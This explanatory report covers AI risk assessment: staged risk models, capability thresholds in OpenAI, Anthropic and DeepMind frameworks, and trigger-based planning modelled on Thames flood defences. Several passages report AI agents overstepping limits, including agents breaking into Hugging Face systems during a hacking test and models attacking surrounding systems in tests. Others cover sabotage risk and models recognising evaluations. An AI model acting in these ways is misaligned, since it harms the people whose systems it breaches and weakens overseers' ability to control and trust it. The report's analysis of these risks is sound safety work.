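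Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over precision and preferred "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Assessors place each likelihood in one of nine levels, which mostly differ by factors of ten or more, and each harm in one of six. A standard risk matrix then turns the pair into a risk level, so the method keeps some of the matrix's faults. The highest likelihood level starts at odds of about one in ten, so a rise from 16% to 45% a year would not change the row's level. The assessors' log would still contain the reasoning for each step, which an ordinary register lacks.

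The method exists as a spreadsheet, which was in its first round of user testing when the paper came out. Its checklist could help a developer find missing scenarios before building detailed risk models of the most serious ones. The invented company has less use for a checklist built around one AI system, because it doesn't know which system its attackers will use.

### How far off the answer can be

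A figure of 16% looks more certain than the four guesses behind it. The usual remedy is Monte Carlo simulation, which *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) describes. In each run, the computer draws a value at random from the range for each guess and calculates the outcome. Thousands of runs produce a distribution of results.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that each of the four numbers behind the 16% is between half and twice its estimate. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel out, and 90% of the simulated frequencies fall between about 4% and 60% a year. The average is about 22%, because doubling a number adds more than halving it takes away. There is about a 70% chance that the true frequency is above 10%, which would be useful to directors with a 10% limit. The $5m loss would need a range too, and rare, very large losses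 need separate treatment.

The errors may well be related, because one mistaken belief about the new AI model could affect all four numbers. Halving every number would lower the frequency to 1%, while doubling every number would raise it to about 2.6 attacks a year. SaferAI's simulations allow for some of this by taking all the numbers in each run from the same expert. They don't account for the fact that more criminals are likely to try an attack once it succeeds more often.

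The staged model is therefore not much more precise than the head of security's earlier range of 4% to 32%, but it lets people see which number they disagree about and collect evidence on it. Murray and colleagues concluded from the pilot study that the largest uncertainty may be about which measurements matter in the real world, and that more hacking puzzles would not help. They would prefer uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI.

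Benchmarks have other weaknesses as indicators. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests the ability to deceive people, although amateur phishing had the largest estimated increase of the nine scenarios. Benchmarks also stop tracking progress once AI models can solve every task, because a better model gets the same score and the estimated risk stops rising. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% by October 2025. The AI Security Institute reported that two AI models could solve its hardest simulated network, which suggests that attackers may soon reach the top of these scales, if they haven't already.

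### The record of AI forecasts

Estimates of future risk depend on forecasts of AI progress, which have mostly been too low. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. The public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) were furthest off. AI experts were closer but still underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

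Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90bn in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies reached $100bn in July. Todd had been more bullish than most, but predicted that AI models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

These errors are in forecasts of how fast AI improves, which a staged risk model doesn't need to estimate today's risk. Experts estimate, for example, how likely an attack is to succeed if an AI model can solve a certain task, and the company can then combine their estimates with the latest test results. It needs a forecast only to estimate next year's risk, and Todd's results are a reason to include a scenario in which AI improves faster than most forecasters expect.

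The experts' conditional answers could also be wrong, though it is less clear in which direction. Experts who underestimate AI progress might also underestimate what a given test score means for attackers. But benchmark scores could equally overstate what AI models can do on messy real networks, as the lower group in the pilot study believed.

### Checks against real incidents

The published checks on these risk models mostly compare them with expert opinion. In one, Murray and colleagues altered three of the twelve baseline probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity reviewer, who objected to all three. In another, they confirmed that the simulated experts gave higher estimates for more capable AI models. Both checks suggest the process catches some mistakes, but neither shows that its predictions are accurate. Murray and colleagues say there is too little data on harm from AI to test the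 risk models properly.

Jackson and colleagues propose seven kinds of test for a Bayesian network. The most demanding checks whether a network that uses only earlier evidence can predict new incidents, such as the 2025 espionage campaign in which, according to Anthropic, AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. They leave that test to future research.

A researcher could also test SaferAI's risk models against the events of autumn 2026, by entering the benchmark scores of the AI models available in September and comparing the predicted increase in attacks with the fivefold jump in Japan's breach reports. The comparison would be rough, because the Japanese figures don't isolate AI's effect. A smaller increase than predicted wouldn't prove a risk model wrong, because SaferAI's models leave out improvements in defences.

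Testing one stage at a time should be quicker than waiting for complete attacks. The invented company has too few records to do this, but a security supplier that protects a thousand similar companies would expect about 38 attempts a week at the January rate and 77 after the rate had doubled. It could notice that change within weeks. It would expect less than one successful attack a week if each company had a 4% chance of one a year, and about three if the chance were 16%. The data are hard to get because attackers rarely reveal their failures and companies often keep quiet about attacks to protect their reputations.

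## What do capability thresholds do in place of a likelihood score?

Developers often have to decide within weeks whether to release a new model, which is too soon to get a dependable probability of harm from a staged risk model or a security supplier's records. Most frontier developers therefore rely on capability thresholds, because they can test whether a model can do a specified dangerous thing. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in 2023, and eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

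### One model, step by step

OpenAI's handling of its model Astra in August 2026 shows how a threshold works. (GPT-6.2 Astra, which took the ARC-AGI-3 test in November, is a later version.)

A framework begins with a threat model, a description of who might cause harm with an AI system and how. In one of OpenAI's threat models, attackers use an AI model to break into well-protected computer systems. The company's framework covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

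The next step is to decide what a model would have to be able to do for that threat to become serious. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one at the Critical level could open new routes. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

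Evaluations then show whether a model has reached the level. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public. Astra did far better on it than the previous model and also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In a separate expert-led assessment, it broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives these results as grounds for calling Astra the company's first Critical model.

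Tests can miss abilities, for example if testers give the model poor instructions or too few tools, so developers need a margin for error. One common practice, listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, is to draw out a model's full capabilities during evaluation. Another is to act before the evidence is conclusive. On 7 August, more than three weeks before it called Astra Critical, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that level, and it began applying the stricter rules.

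The last step is to apply safeguards, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires before release for a High model and also during development for a Critical model. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also isolated the computers that run the model's code and began monitoring every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The company also stopped one type of training on its latest models for two weeks after a separate incident in which its AI agents, while taking a hacking test, broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

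These decisions took 25 days, from the first announcement to the Critical finding, so a register reviewed quarterly might have missed the whole episode. Nobody had to agree on a percentage before OpenAI acted. But the company still had to judge likelihood when it decided, on 1 September, that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Its evidence included a test in which Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get past its safeguards, compared with 59% for the previous model. Other layers may stop the roughly one in twelve requests that got through, but somebody has to judge how often they will and how much harm the rest could do.

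### Limits stated as a probability

Some industries make that last judgement against a risk threshold. The best-known is in aviation, where any catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems must have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight-hour.

Regulators derived the figure from accident records. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight-hours, and roughly a tenth of them came from failures in the aircraft's systems. That gave a target of one accident per ten million flight-hours for all system failures together. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the target equally among them.

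Britain's nuclear regulator expects the yearly risk of death from an accident, for a member of the public living near a site, to be below one in 10,000, and operators should aim for one in a million. The yearly chance of an accident that kills 100 or more people should be below one in 100,000, and operators should aim for one in ten million. When a risk falls between the two figures in either case, operators must keep reducing it as far as is reasonably practicable.

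Limits like these directly specify how much danger people will accept, and they allow comparison between very different hazards. But they only work if someone can estimate the risk well enough to compare it with the limit. AI developers lack the part failure rates and decades of flight records that aircraft engineers have. SaferAI's cyber estimates could differ more than tenfold depending on whether humans or simulated experts supplied them.

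In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because the real concern is harm, but much harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that risk threshold to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. If risk estimates improve, risk thresholds could guide decisions more directly. They also think regulators should eventually set the risk thresholds, because the public bears much of the risk.

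A developer can derive a capability threshold from a limit on likelihood. Suppose it accepts at most a one in 1,000 chance a year that its model enables an attack costing $10bn, and expects 50 capable groups to try. Each group's chance of success must stay below about one in 50,000. If safeguards stop nine groups in ten from getting useful help, the limit for a group that does get help is about one in 5,000. The developer asks experts which test results would indicate that much help, and sets its threshold with a safety margin below those results. From then on, its staff only have to compare each new model's test results with the threshold.

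The threshold is only as good as the assumptions behind it. If it assumes that 50 groups will attempt an attack and 500 do, it is ten times too lenient, and no test of the model would reveal the mistake. The developer would have to revisit the calculation whenever it learned something new about attackers, just as a risk owner has to revisit a score.

Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI define tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and may add risk estimates. They must also include a safety margin in case the model improves after its assessment, the tests understated its abilities, or the safeguards fail. The Code doesn't fix the size of the margin. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework describing how its practices fit the Code and California's AI safety law.

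### What Google DeepMind and Anthropic do

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, covers help with weapons and cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people's beliefs, the automation of AI research, and models that might resist human control. When a model reaches one of the levels, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low, before releasing the model. For the AI research levels, it also does this before large-scale internal use, because a model that speeds up AI research could be dangerous without any outside users.

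Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began as a set of if-then commitments. If a model passed a capability level, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards, known as an AI Safety Level (ASL). The company defined the second and third levels in detail and left the higher ones mostly blank until it knew more. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Many readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

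Version 3, released on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. The table summarizes the four thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and gives the company's own plan for each.

| What AI systems can do | What Anthropic plans to do regardless of rivals |
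|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or stronger ones, including filters that block dangerous content |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses |
| Sabotage important work in organisations that rely on them heavily | Publish the models' capabilities, the monitoring in place and the overall risk |
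| Fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Pursue ambitious security projects, keep central logs of AI development, test the models' behaviour and submit its reports to outside review |

The industry recommendations are much stricter. For instance, at the last threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that even users backed by leading states won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic will try to promote these standards but does not commit to meeting them alone.

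Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July. One revision clarified that the company can still pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. Another changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, and a third let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, request outside reviews. Anthropic's policy page (2026), last updated on 2 December, still lists version 3.4 as the newest.

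The threshold for automated research has changed the most. Version 2.2 had two levels, the lower of which was a model that could do the job of an entry-level remote researcher. Version 3.4 has a single threshold, which a company reaches if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is plausibly driving progress at twice the normal rate. In Anthropic's example of the second test, a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in the scale of training, so doubling the rate would give an 81-fold increase.

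In November, Anthropic declared that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's share-offering documents, in which it based the finding on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. The day before the declaration, Anthropic had published an assessment of its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, concluding with some uncertainty that the model itself did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. This allows the company to act early, but the decision therefore depended on a forecast, and no evaluation settled it.

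### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because it often couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) wrote when announcing version 3 that the preset levels had proved far more ambiguous than expected and that evaluation science could not give definite answers, a problem it called a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high either, because a model that answers biology questions well might still be of little help in a laboratory.

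Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards in place for the relevant models in May 2025 as a precaution, without being sure that they were needed. It then had the same difficulty with automated research. On 10 February 2026 it wrote in a note on its policy updates that ruling out its lower research threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

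Anthropic says it supported an extensive laboratory trial whose results were ambiguous, and that better evidence of this kind takes so long to gather that stronger models exist by the time a study finishes. In the best published example, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave some of them access to AI models, while the others had only the internet. Both groups attempted real laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps needed to produce a virus.

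In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range of 0.74 to 2.62. The data therefore fit both a slight hindrance and more than a doubling.

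The trial can't show whether that result is above or below a threshold defined as "significantly help". So few people completed the tasks that the trial would have needed more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% rate. A threshold phrased as "doubles a novice's chance of success" would at least have let the researchers work out how large a trial to run.

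The trial ran from June to August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026, the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. The results are good evidence that the models of mid-2025 gave novices no large advantage, but they are weak evidence about Opus 4.6 and weaker still about today's models. Capability thresholds therefore have a problem similar to that of outdated likelihood scores. A developer can run quick tests on every new model, but the slower studies that show what those test results mean in practice always describe an older one.

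Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and rival companies to act together, but the ambiguity left it with a weak public case. It said it also rewrote the policy because the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and because some of the safeguards planned for higher levels might be impossible for one company to implement alone. As an example, it cited the think tank RAND's view that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

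### Written reports in place of a score

Under version 3, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. A developer's register might give "AI model sabotages our research" a likelihood band and an impact band. The report instead describes how the harm could happen, what the models can do, how they behave, which safeguards exist and how well they work, and gives an overall assessment. It covers the company's activities as a whole, including models it uses only internally.

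Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February gave its assessments as short phrases. It rated the risk from sabotage and from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from automated research as "very low". It rated new types of weapon as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

In the August edition, Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for hazards such as models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions. The company cited recent security incidents, including cyberattacks by three of its models during internal tests, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). The report also covered two unreleased models, one of which staff were already using heavily.

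These phrases have the same weakness as the words in a register. The February summary attaches no percentages to "very low" and "low", so it is hard to know how a board member or regulator would interpret "very low but not negligible". Nor can anyone later check the rating against the outcomes of many similar cases, as they could with a stated 4%.

The reports improve on a score by giving their reasoning. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* makes its case on sabotage in eight numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the threat modelling is sufficient. Its limitations section acknowledges that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale. An outside expert can dispute the claim about covert capabilities without disputing the rest, and can say what evidence would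 refute it, which a critic can't do with the 6 in the invented company's matrix.

The format is too expensive for an ordinary company to use for every risk. It suits a developer with four catastrophic risks better than a retailer with two hundred risks of all kinds.

### What a capability level leaves out

A threshold describes what a model can do, but harm also depends on factors such as how many people would misuse the model, its safeguards and its targets' defences. A model just below a threshold may cause more harm than one above it if more people can get hold of it. The Hugging Face break-in is a warning, because the agents involved were all below OpenAI's Critical level. Astra had no part in it, and OpenAI hadn't designated any earlier model as Critical. The models' tendencies mattered at least as much as their skill in later tests that imitated the conditions of the incident without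 the usual safeguards. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack surrounding systems 56% of the time, while Astra, the more capable model, never did.

Defenders of thresholds can answer that capability is a necessary condition for many harms. If no model can guide a novice through making a weapon, it doesn't matter how many novices try. That argument is strong while models are clearly below a threshold, but weaker once they have passed it or it is unclear whether they have. The case for safety must then rest on safeguards and behaviour, which is partly why Anthropic moved from levels to written assessments.

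SaferAI, the organisation behind the cyber risk models, raised a second problem when it rated twelve companies' frameworks in 2025. No company scored above 35%, and the lack of quantified risk tolerances was among the most widespread gaps. Without a stated tolerance, a reader can't tell how much risk a company thinks its thresholds allow, and two companies with the same threshold may be accepting very different risks. The companies could reply that a precise limit is little use when risk estimates may be wrong by a factor of ten. Koessler and colleagues' approach partly answers this, because even a rough limit would make a company explain why it set its threshold where it did, and others could then challenge the explanation.

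The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could escape human control, thinks the frameworks imply unjustified confidence. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), two of its researchers, Barnett and Thiergart, argue that many of the assumptions behind evaluations can't currently be justified. Developers assume that they have thought of all the important threats, that their test tasks are good stand-ins for real ones, and that they have drawn out everything a model can do. If Barnett and Thiergart are right, a passed evaluation means only that one set of testers, using one set of tasks, didn't find the danger.

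Anthropic now concedes much of this and partly declares the assumptions in its numbered claims. But it disagrees with Barnett and Thiergart about what to do when an assumption can't be justified. They want regulation that would stop development, while Anthropic reports its uncertainty and may continue.

### Comparing risk with what rivals have done

Anthropic continues because it believes that stopping alone might make the world less safe, since developers with weaker protections would then set the pace. Its Risk Reports therefore assess two quantities. Absolute risk is the risk there would be across the industry if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. Marginal risk is what Anthropic's own systems add to the risk already posed by other developers' systems.

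Considering marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what already exists, is reasonable because withholding help that attackers can already get from a freely downloadable model protects few people. But if every developer reasons this way, total risk can rise without anyone taking a large step. Suppose the yearly chance of some catastrophe is 1%, and each developer releases a model only if it raises the existing risk by no more than a tenth. After ten releases the chance is 2.6%, and after 25 it is almost 11%. In the spring, METR published results for notable models at a rate of more than twenty a year, so 25 releases could take little more than a year. This calculation pessimistically assumes that every release raises the risk by the full tenth, but no single release would look like the cause.

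The same creep can go unnoticed in a register. If the head of security compared each new estimate only with the last one, ten increases of a tenth would look like ten minor updates. The company could solve this by keeping the original estimate in the register, but the industry would need somebody to track the total and have the authority to act on it.

Anthropic has some safeguards against misusing the argument. If it goes ahead partly because of an assessment of marginal risk, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. It must also publish its view of absolute risk, so in principle it could announce that the industry's risk was unacceptably high while carrying on itself.

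In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The company suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

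Perplexity would be easier to compare between companies than biology test results. But it is an even less direct indicator of harm than a hacking score, because it measures general ability. Someone would still have to work out which dangers come with each level of perplexity.

### Was version 3 a retreat?

Version 3 divided people who had supported the earlier policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions. He expects the new policy to have some influence on the company but describes its fundamental design principle as flexibility. A flexible policy is a weak check on a company under commercial pressure that has a strong model and incomplete safeguards, which is the situation people wanted a check for.

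According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledges that the biggest change was giving up the implied promise to pause. He defends the change on the grounds that the ASL-3 protections took great effort to build, the highest security standards are out of reach for now, and adequate regulation doesn't look likely. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause. Managers have the same motive when they bargain a risk out of the top corner of a heat map.

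Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to Anthropic's new policy but became more positive as they studied the details. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause, and the old policy let the company lower its safeguards if rivals lacked similar ones. Anthropic hasn't weakened any existing protection. They value the Risk Reports, particularly for covering models that the public can't use, and they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

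They still see drawbacks to dropping the promise. It makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and a critical report will attract less attention than a pause would have. Other companies may copy the weaker commitments without copying the reports. Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and version 3.0 required outside review only under narrow conditions.

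The best argument for the change is about incentives, but it applies to the new system too. A company that writes its own risk assessment has a reason to prefer "low" to "moderate", just as it had a reason to stay below a threshold. Outsiders can now read the company's reasoning, but whether that disciplines the company depends on whether reviewers have enough access and independence to contradict it.

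### What this offers a company that builds no models

The thresholds give the invented company little direct protection. They concern harm far larger than its $5m loss, and OpenAI's Critical level is about breaking into well-protected systems through unknown flaws. The AI-attack row is about a known flaw that the company hasn't repaired, and a model well below Critical may be good enough to exploit it. Anthropic's four thresholds don't include cyberattacks, and Williams and Freund note that version 3 dropped the earlier references to them without explanation. Developers who publish no framework, or who release models that anyone can download and alter, are another gap.

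The announcements are still useful evidence. On 7 August, the head of security could have read that a leading developer could no longer rule out Critical cyber abilities in an unreleased model. That was a good reason to stop trusting the 4% from January, though it didn't show the new likelihood of an attack on the company. The announcement also came weeks before customers could use the model, which left some time to install fixes.

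## How can triggers be set early enough to act on?

OpenAI's announcement of 7 August gave the invented company a few weeks' notice. Without a plan, the head of security would have spent those weeks calling a meeting, agreeing on a response and finding the money. Scenario triggers let a company do this work in advance. Managers describe a few plausible futures and choose a sign that would show each one is arriving. They then set the value of that sign that will trigger a response, and agree on what the response is, who will carry it out and which budget will pay for it.

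For the AI-attack row, one such future might be a flood of automated attacks. The sign could be the number of attempted break-ins the company's security supplier sees each week, and the trigger could be a 40% rise that lasts a month. The IT director would then start a project to install urgent fixes within hours, using $200,000 that the board had already approved. The managers can agree on this plan without agreeing on how likely the attacks are.

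### Planning without a single forecast

Military and flood planners worked out most of this method. In the early 1990s the US Army's long-range planners were extrapolating from current trends, which worked badly once the Soviet Union had collapsed. The think tank RAND offered an alternative in *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993). Planners start from an existing plan, list the assumptions behind it and identify which of them could fail. For each vulnerable assumption, they define signposts, events or thresholds that clearly show the assumption weakening. They also define shaping actions, which try to control whether the assumption fails, and hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case it does.

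Good signposts are hard to find. Army planners imagined a world in which the United Nations replaced the United States as the main peacekeeper, but no single UN mission would have proved this shift. Signposts for weapons were easier to find, because the Army knew roughly how long a new weapon takes to get from demonstration to the field. An AI model, however, can go from announcement to customers within weeks.

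The oil company Shell had more success. It was considering a gas platform in the North Atlantic that would cost billions of dollars and relied on gas prices staying high. Prices could collapse if European countries dropped an informal limit of 35% on the Soviet share of their market. Shell's planners decided that political reform in Moscow would bring this about, and looked for people who might lead it. Their list included Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Agenbegyan. In 1985, Gorbachev made Agenbegyan his chief economic adviser. The strategist Peter Schwartz tells this story in a book, but doesn't specify what Shell did when this sign appeared. It is also a single success that someone chose to report. Dewar and colleagues admit that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works.

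Lempert and colleagues later developed robust decision making, in which analysts test each candidate plan by computer against hundreds of plausible futures. They look for the conditions that make a plan fail and prefer plans that work in many futures. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot et al., 2013) focuses on the order of decisions. Every measure has a point beyond which it no longer meets its objective, and planners map which measures could follow it. They then monitor for a signal that comes early enough to put the next measure in place.

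### London's flood plan

The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, used similar ideas in Thames Estuary 2100, a plan published with its partners in 2012. London's defences include 330 km of walls and embankments and the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river that the agency closes against very high tides. These defences protect 1.42 million people and homes worth £321bn, according to the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021).

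The agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the walls and the use of the barrier. It checks them every five years and revises the whole plan every ten. If the sea rises faster than expected, the agency can bring a deadline forward or switch to a different set of measures. The walls must still reach the same heights, but by different dates.

Under the plan, the barrier should close no more than 50 times a year on average, because more closures would leave too little time for maintenance. This limit resembles a company's tolerated level of risk, but the number of closures is a poor trigger. Between 1982 and 2020, only eight years had more than five closures, yet the year from mid-2013 had 50. In 2021 the agency could find no statistically significant increase, although the sea had been rising throughout. If the agency waited for the average to reach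 50, it would have no time left to raise the upstream walls, which is how it plans to reduce closures.

The agency therefore projects closures years ahead. Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* describes a simulation that combines sea-level rise with tidal cycles, storm surges and the accuracy of forecasts. Its results helped move the deadline for raising the upstream walls from 2065 to 2050. According to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the time allowed for planning the downstream upgrades also rose from 5 years to between 10 and 15, and the deadline for choosing how to replace or upgrade the barrier moved from 2050 to 2040. The chosen option must be working by 2070. Until it chooses, the agency wants rights to the land for every option, according to its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*.

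These revisions may not have gone far enough. The Greenwich Wire (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in August that senior officials at the agency have told ministers the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060. Rosanes writes in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that the agency has used the gates more often than it expected, so the structure is wearing out faster. The IET, an engineering institution, says a replacement would cost at least £20bn.

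The present barrier and its associated defences took 30 years to plan and build after the floods of 1953, according to *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (2008). If a replacement took as long, one needed by 2060 would have to be decided on by 2030, and one needed by 2050 would have had to be decided on by 2020. The 2040 deadline would be too late for either.

The plan's reviews revealed the problem with the walls decades in advance. The problem with the barrier came partly from wear on the safeguard itself, so the invented company should monitor its own defences as well as the attackers. For instance, it could track how many days it takes to install an urgent fix.

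### Why sea level is easier to watch

Tide gauges at Southend, near the mouth of the Thames, recorded an average sea-level rise of about 1.4 mm a year between 1911 and 2018, and about 3.6 mm a year from 1990. At the faster rate, the sea would rise about 11 cm in the 30 years a new barrier might take, and at double that rate, 22 cm. Planners can allow for that difference by building the barrier higher.

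At a four-month doubling time, AI capability would grow almost threefold in six months, the time the invented company might need just to change how it installs fixes. Engineers know the water level at which a wall overflows, but nobody knows what score on a hacking test corresponds to a break-in at a particular company. London's planners can use official climate projections, while AI experts disagree about the pace of change. Unlike the sea, attackers also respond to defences by changing their methods or targets.

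Future sea level is uncertain, particularly because of the Antarctic ice sheet, but it rises more steadily than a risk that keeps doubling, so its trigger is simpler to calculate. A flood planner can subtract the rise expected during construction from the limit to find the level at which to start building. The owner of a doubling risk has to divide the limit by how many times the risk is expected to multiply before a response is ready.

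### The lead-time rule

Suppose the company tolerates a frequency of R a year and a safeguard takes L months to put in place. If the frequency doubles every T months, it will multiply by 2^(L/T) while the company is working on the safeguard. To finish just as the frequency reaches R, the company must therefore start when the frequency is:

trigger = R × 2^(−L/T)

If the directors tolerate 16% a year, the safeguard takes six months to put in place and the frequency doubles every four months, the frequency will double one and a half times before the safeguard is ready. The trigger is therefore 16% × 2^(−1.5), or 5.7%. A row that starts at 4% in January reaches 5.7% in early March. The safeguard is then ready in early September, when the frequency reaches 16%.

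If the frequency doubles every two months, it doubles three times before the safeguard is ready, so the trigger is 2%. The row was already at 4% in January, so the company has missed its trigger by two months. Even if the company starts at once, the frequency will be 32% when the safeguard is ready in July.

The table gives the trigger for other cases, all assuming that 16% is tolerated. Bold figures are below 4%, so the row has already passed them.

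| Doubling time | 1-month lead time | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 11.3% | 5.7% | **2.0%** | **0.25%** |
| 4 months | 13.5% | 9.5% | 5.7% | **2.0%** |
| 7 months | 14.5% | 11.9% | 8.8% | 4.9% |
| 12 months | 15.1% | 13.5% | 11.3% | 8.0% |

The doubling time is a guess, so the company should test its trigger against several, as in robust decision making. Suppose it sets the trigger at 5.7% and the project takes six months. When the project ends, the frequency will be 8% if the true doubling time is 12 months, 10% if it is seven months, 23% if it is three and 45% if it is two. The trigger keeps the frequency within the limit for any doubling time of four months or more, and the directors can decide whether that is enough.

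The company also needs time to notice that the frequency has reached the trigger. If the frequency crosses it the day after a quarterly review, the owner might not find out for three months. That delay, D, adds to the lead time, so the formula becomes R × 2^(−(L + D)/T). With a four-month doubling time, quarterly reviews lower the trigger from 5.7% to 3.4%, which the frequency has already passed. Monthly reviews lower it to 4.8%, which the frequency reaches in early February. Waiting for the board to approve the money also causes delay, so the board should approve the budget in advance.

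The frequency keeps doubling after a safeguard is finished. If faster fixes cut it to a quarter, it returns to its earlier level after two doublings, which take eight months if the doubling time is four months. The next six-month safeguard must then start no later than two months after the first is finished. If the doubling time is two months, the frequency returns to that level in only four months, so the company would have to start the next safeguard before finishing the first.

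### False alarms

A low trigger will sometimes start a project that turns out to be unnecessary. Whether this matters depends on the cost of waiting. Suppose the frequency really is doubling every four months, and the company waits until it reaches 16% before starting. The frequency climbs to 45% during the six months of work, and the company can expect about 0.14 attacks in that time, for an expected loss of $0.7m. If the faster fixes would have prevented three-quarters of those attacks, waiting costs about $0.53m.

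Suppose the project costs $0.2m more than it saves if the alarm is false. If p is the chance that the alarm is real, acting early is worthwhile when p × $0.53m exceeds (1 − p) × $0.2m, or when p is above about 27%. The company can therefore reasonably act on signals that are wrong more often than right.

The calculation leaves out how people respond to repeated false alarms. Mengesha (2026) warns in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while missed signals let harm build up unnoticed. After two unnecessary projects, the directors might ignore a third alarm even if it was real.

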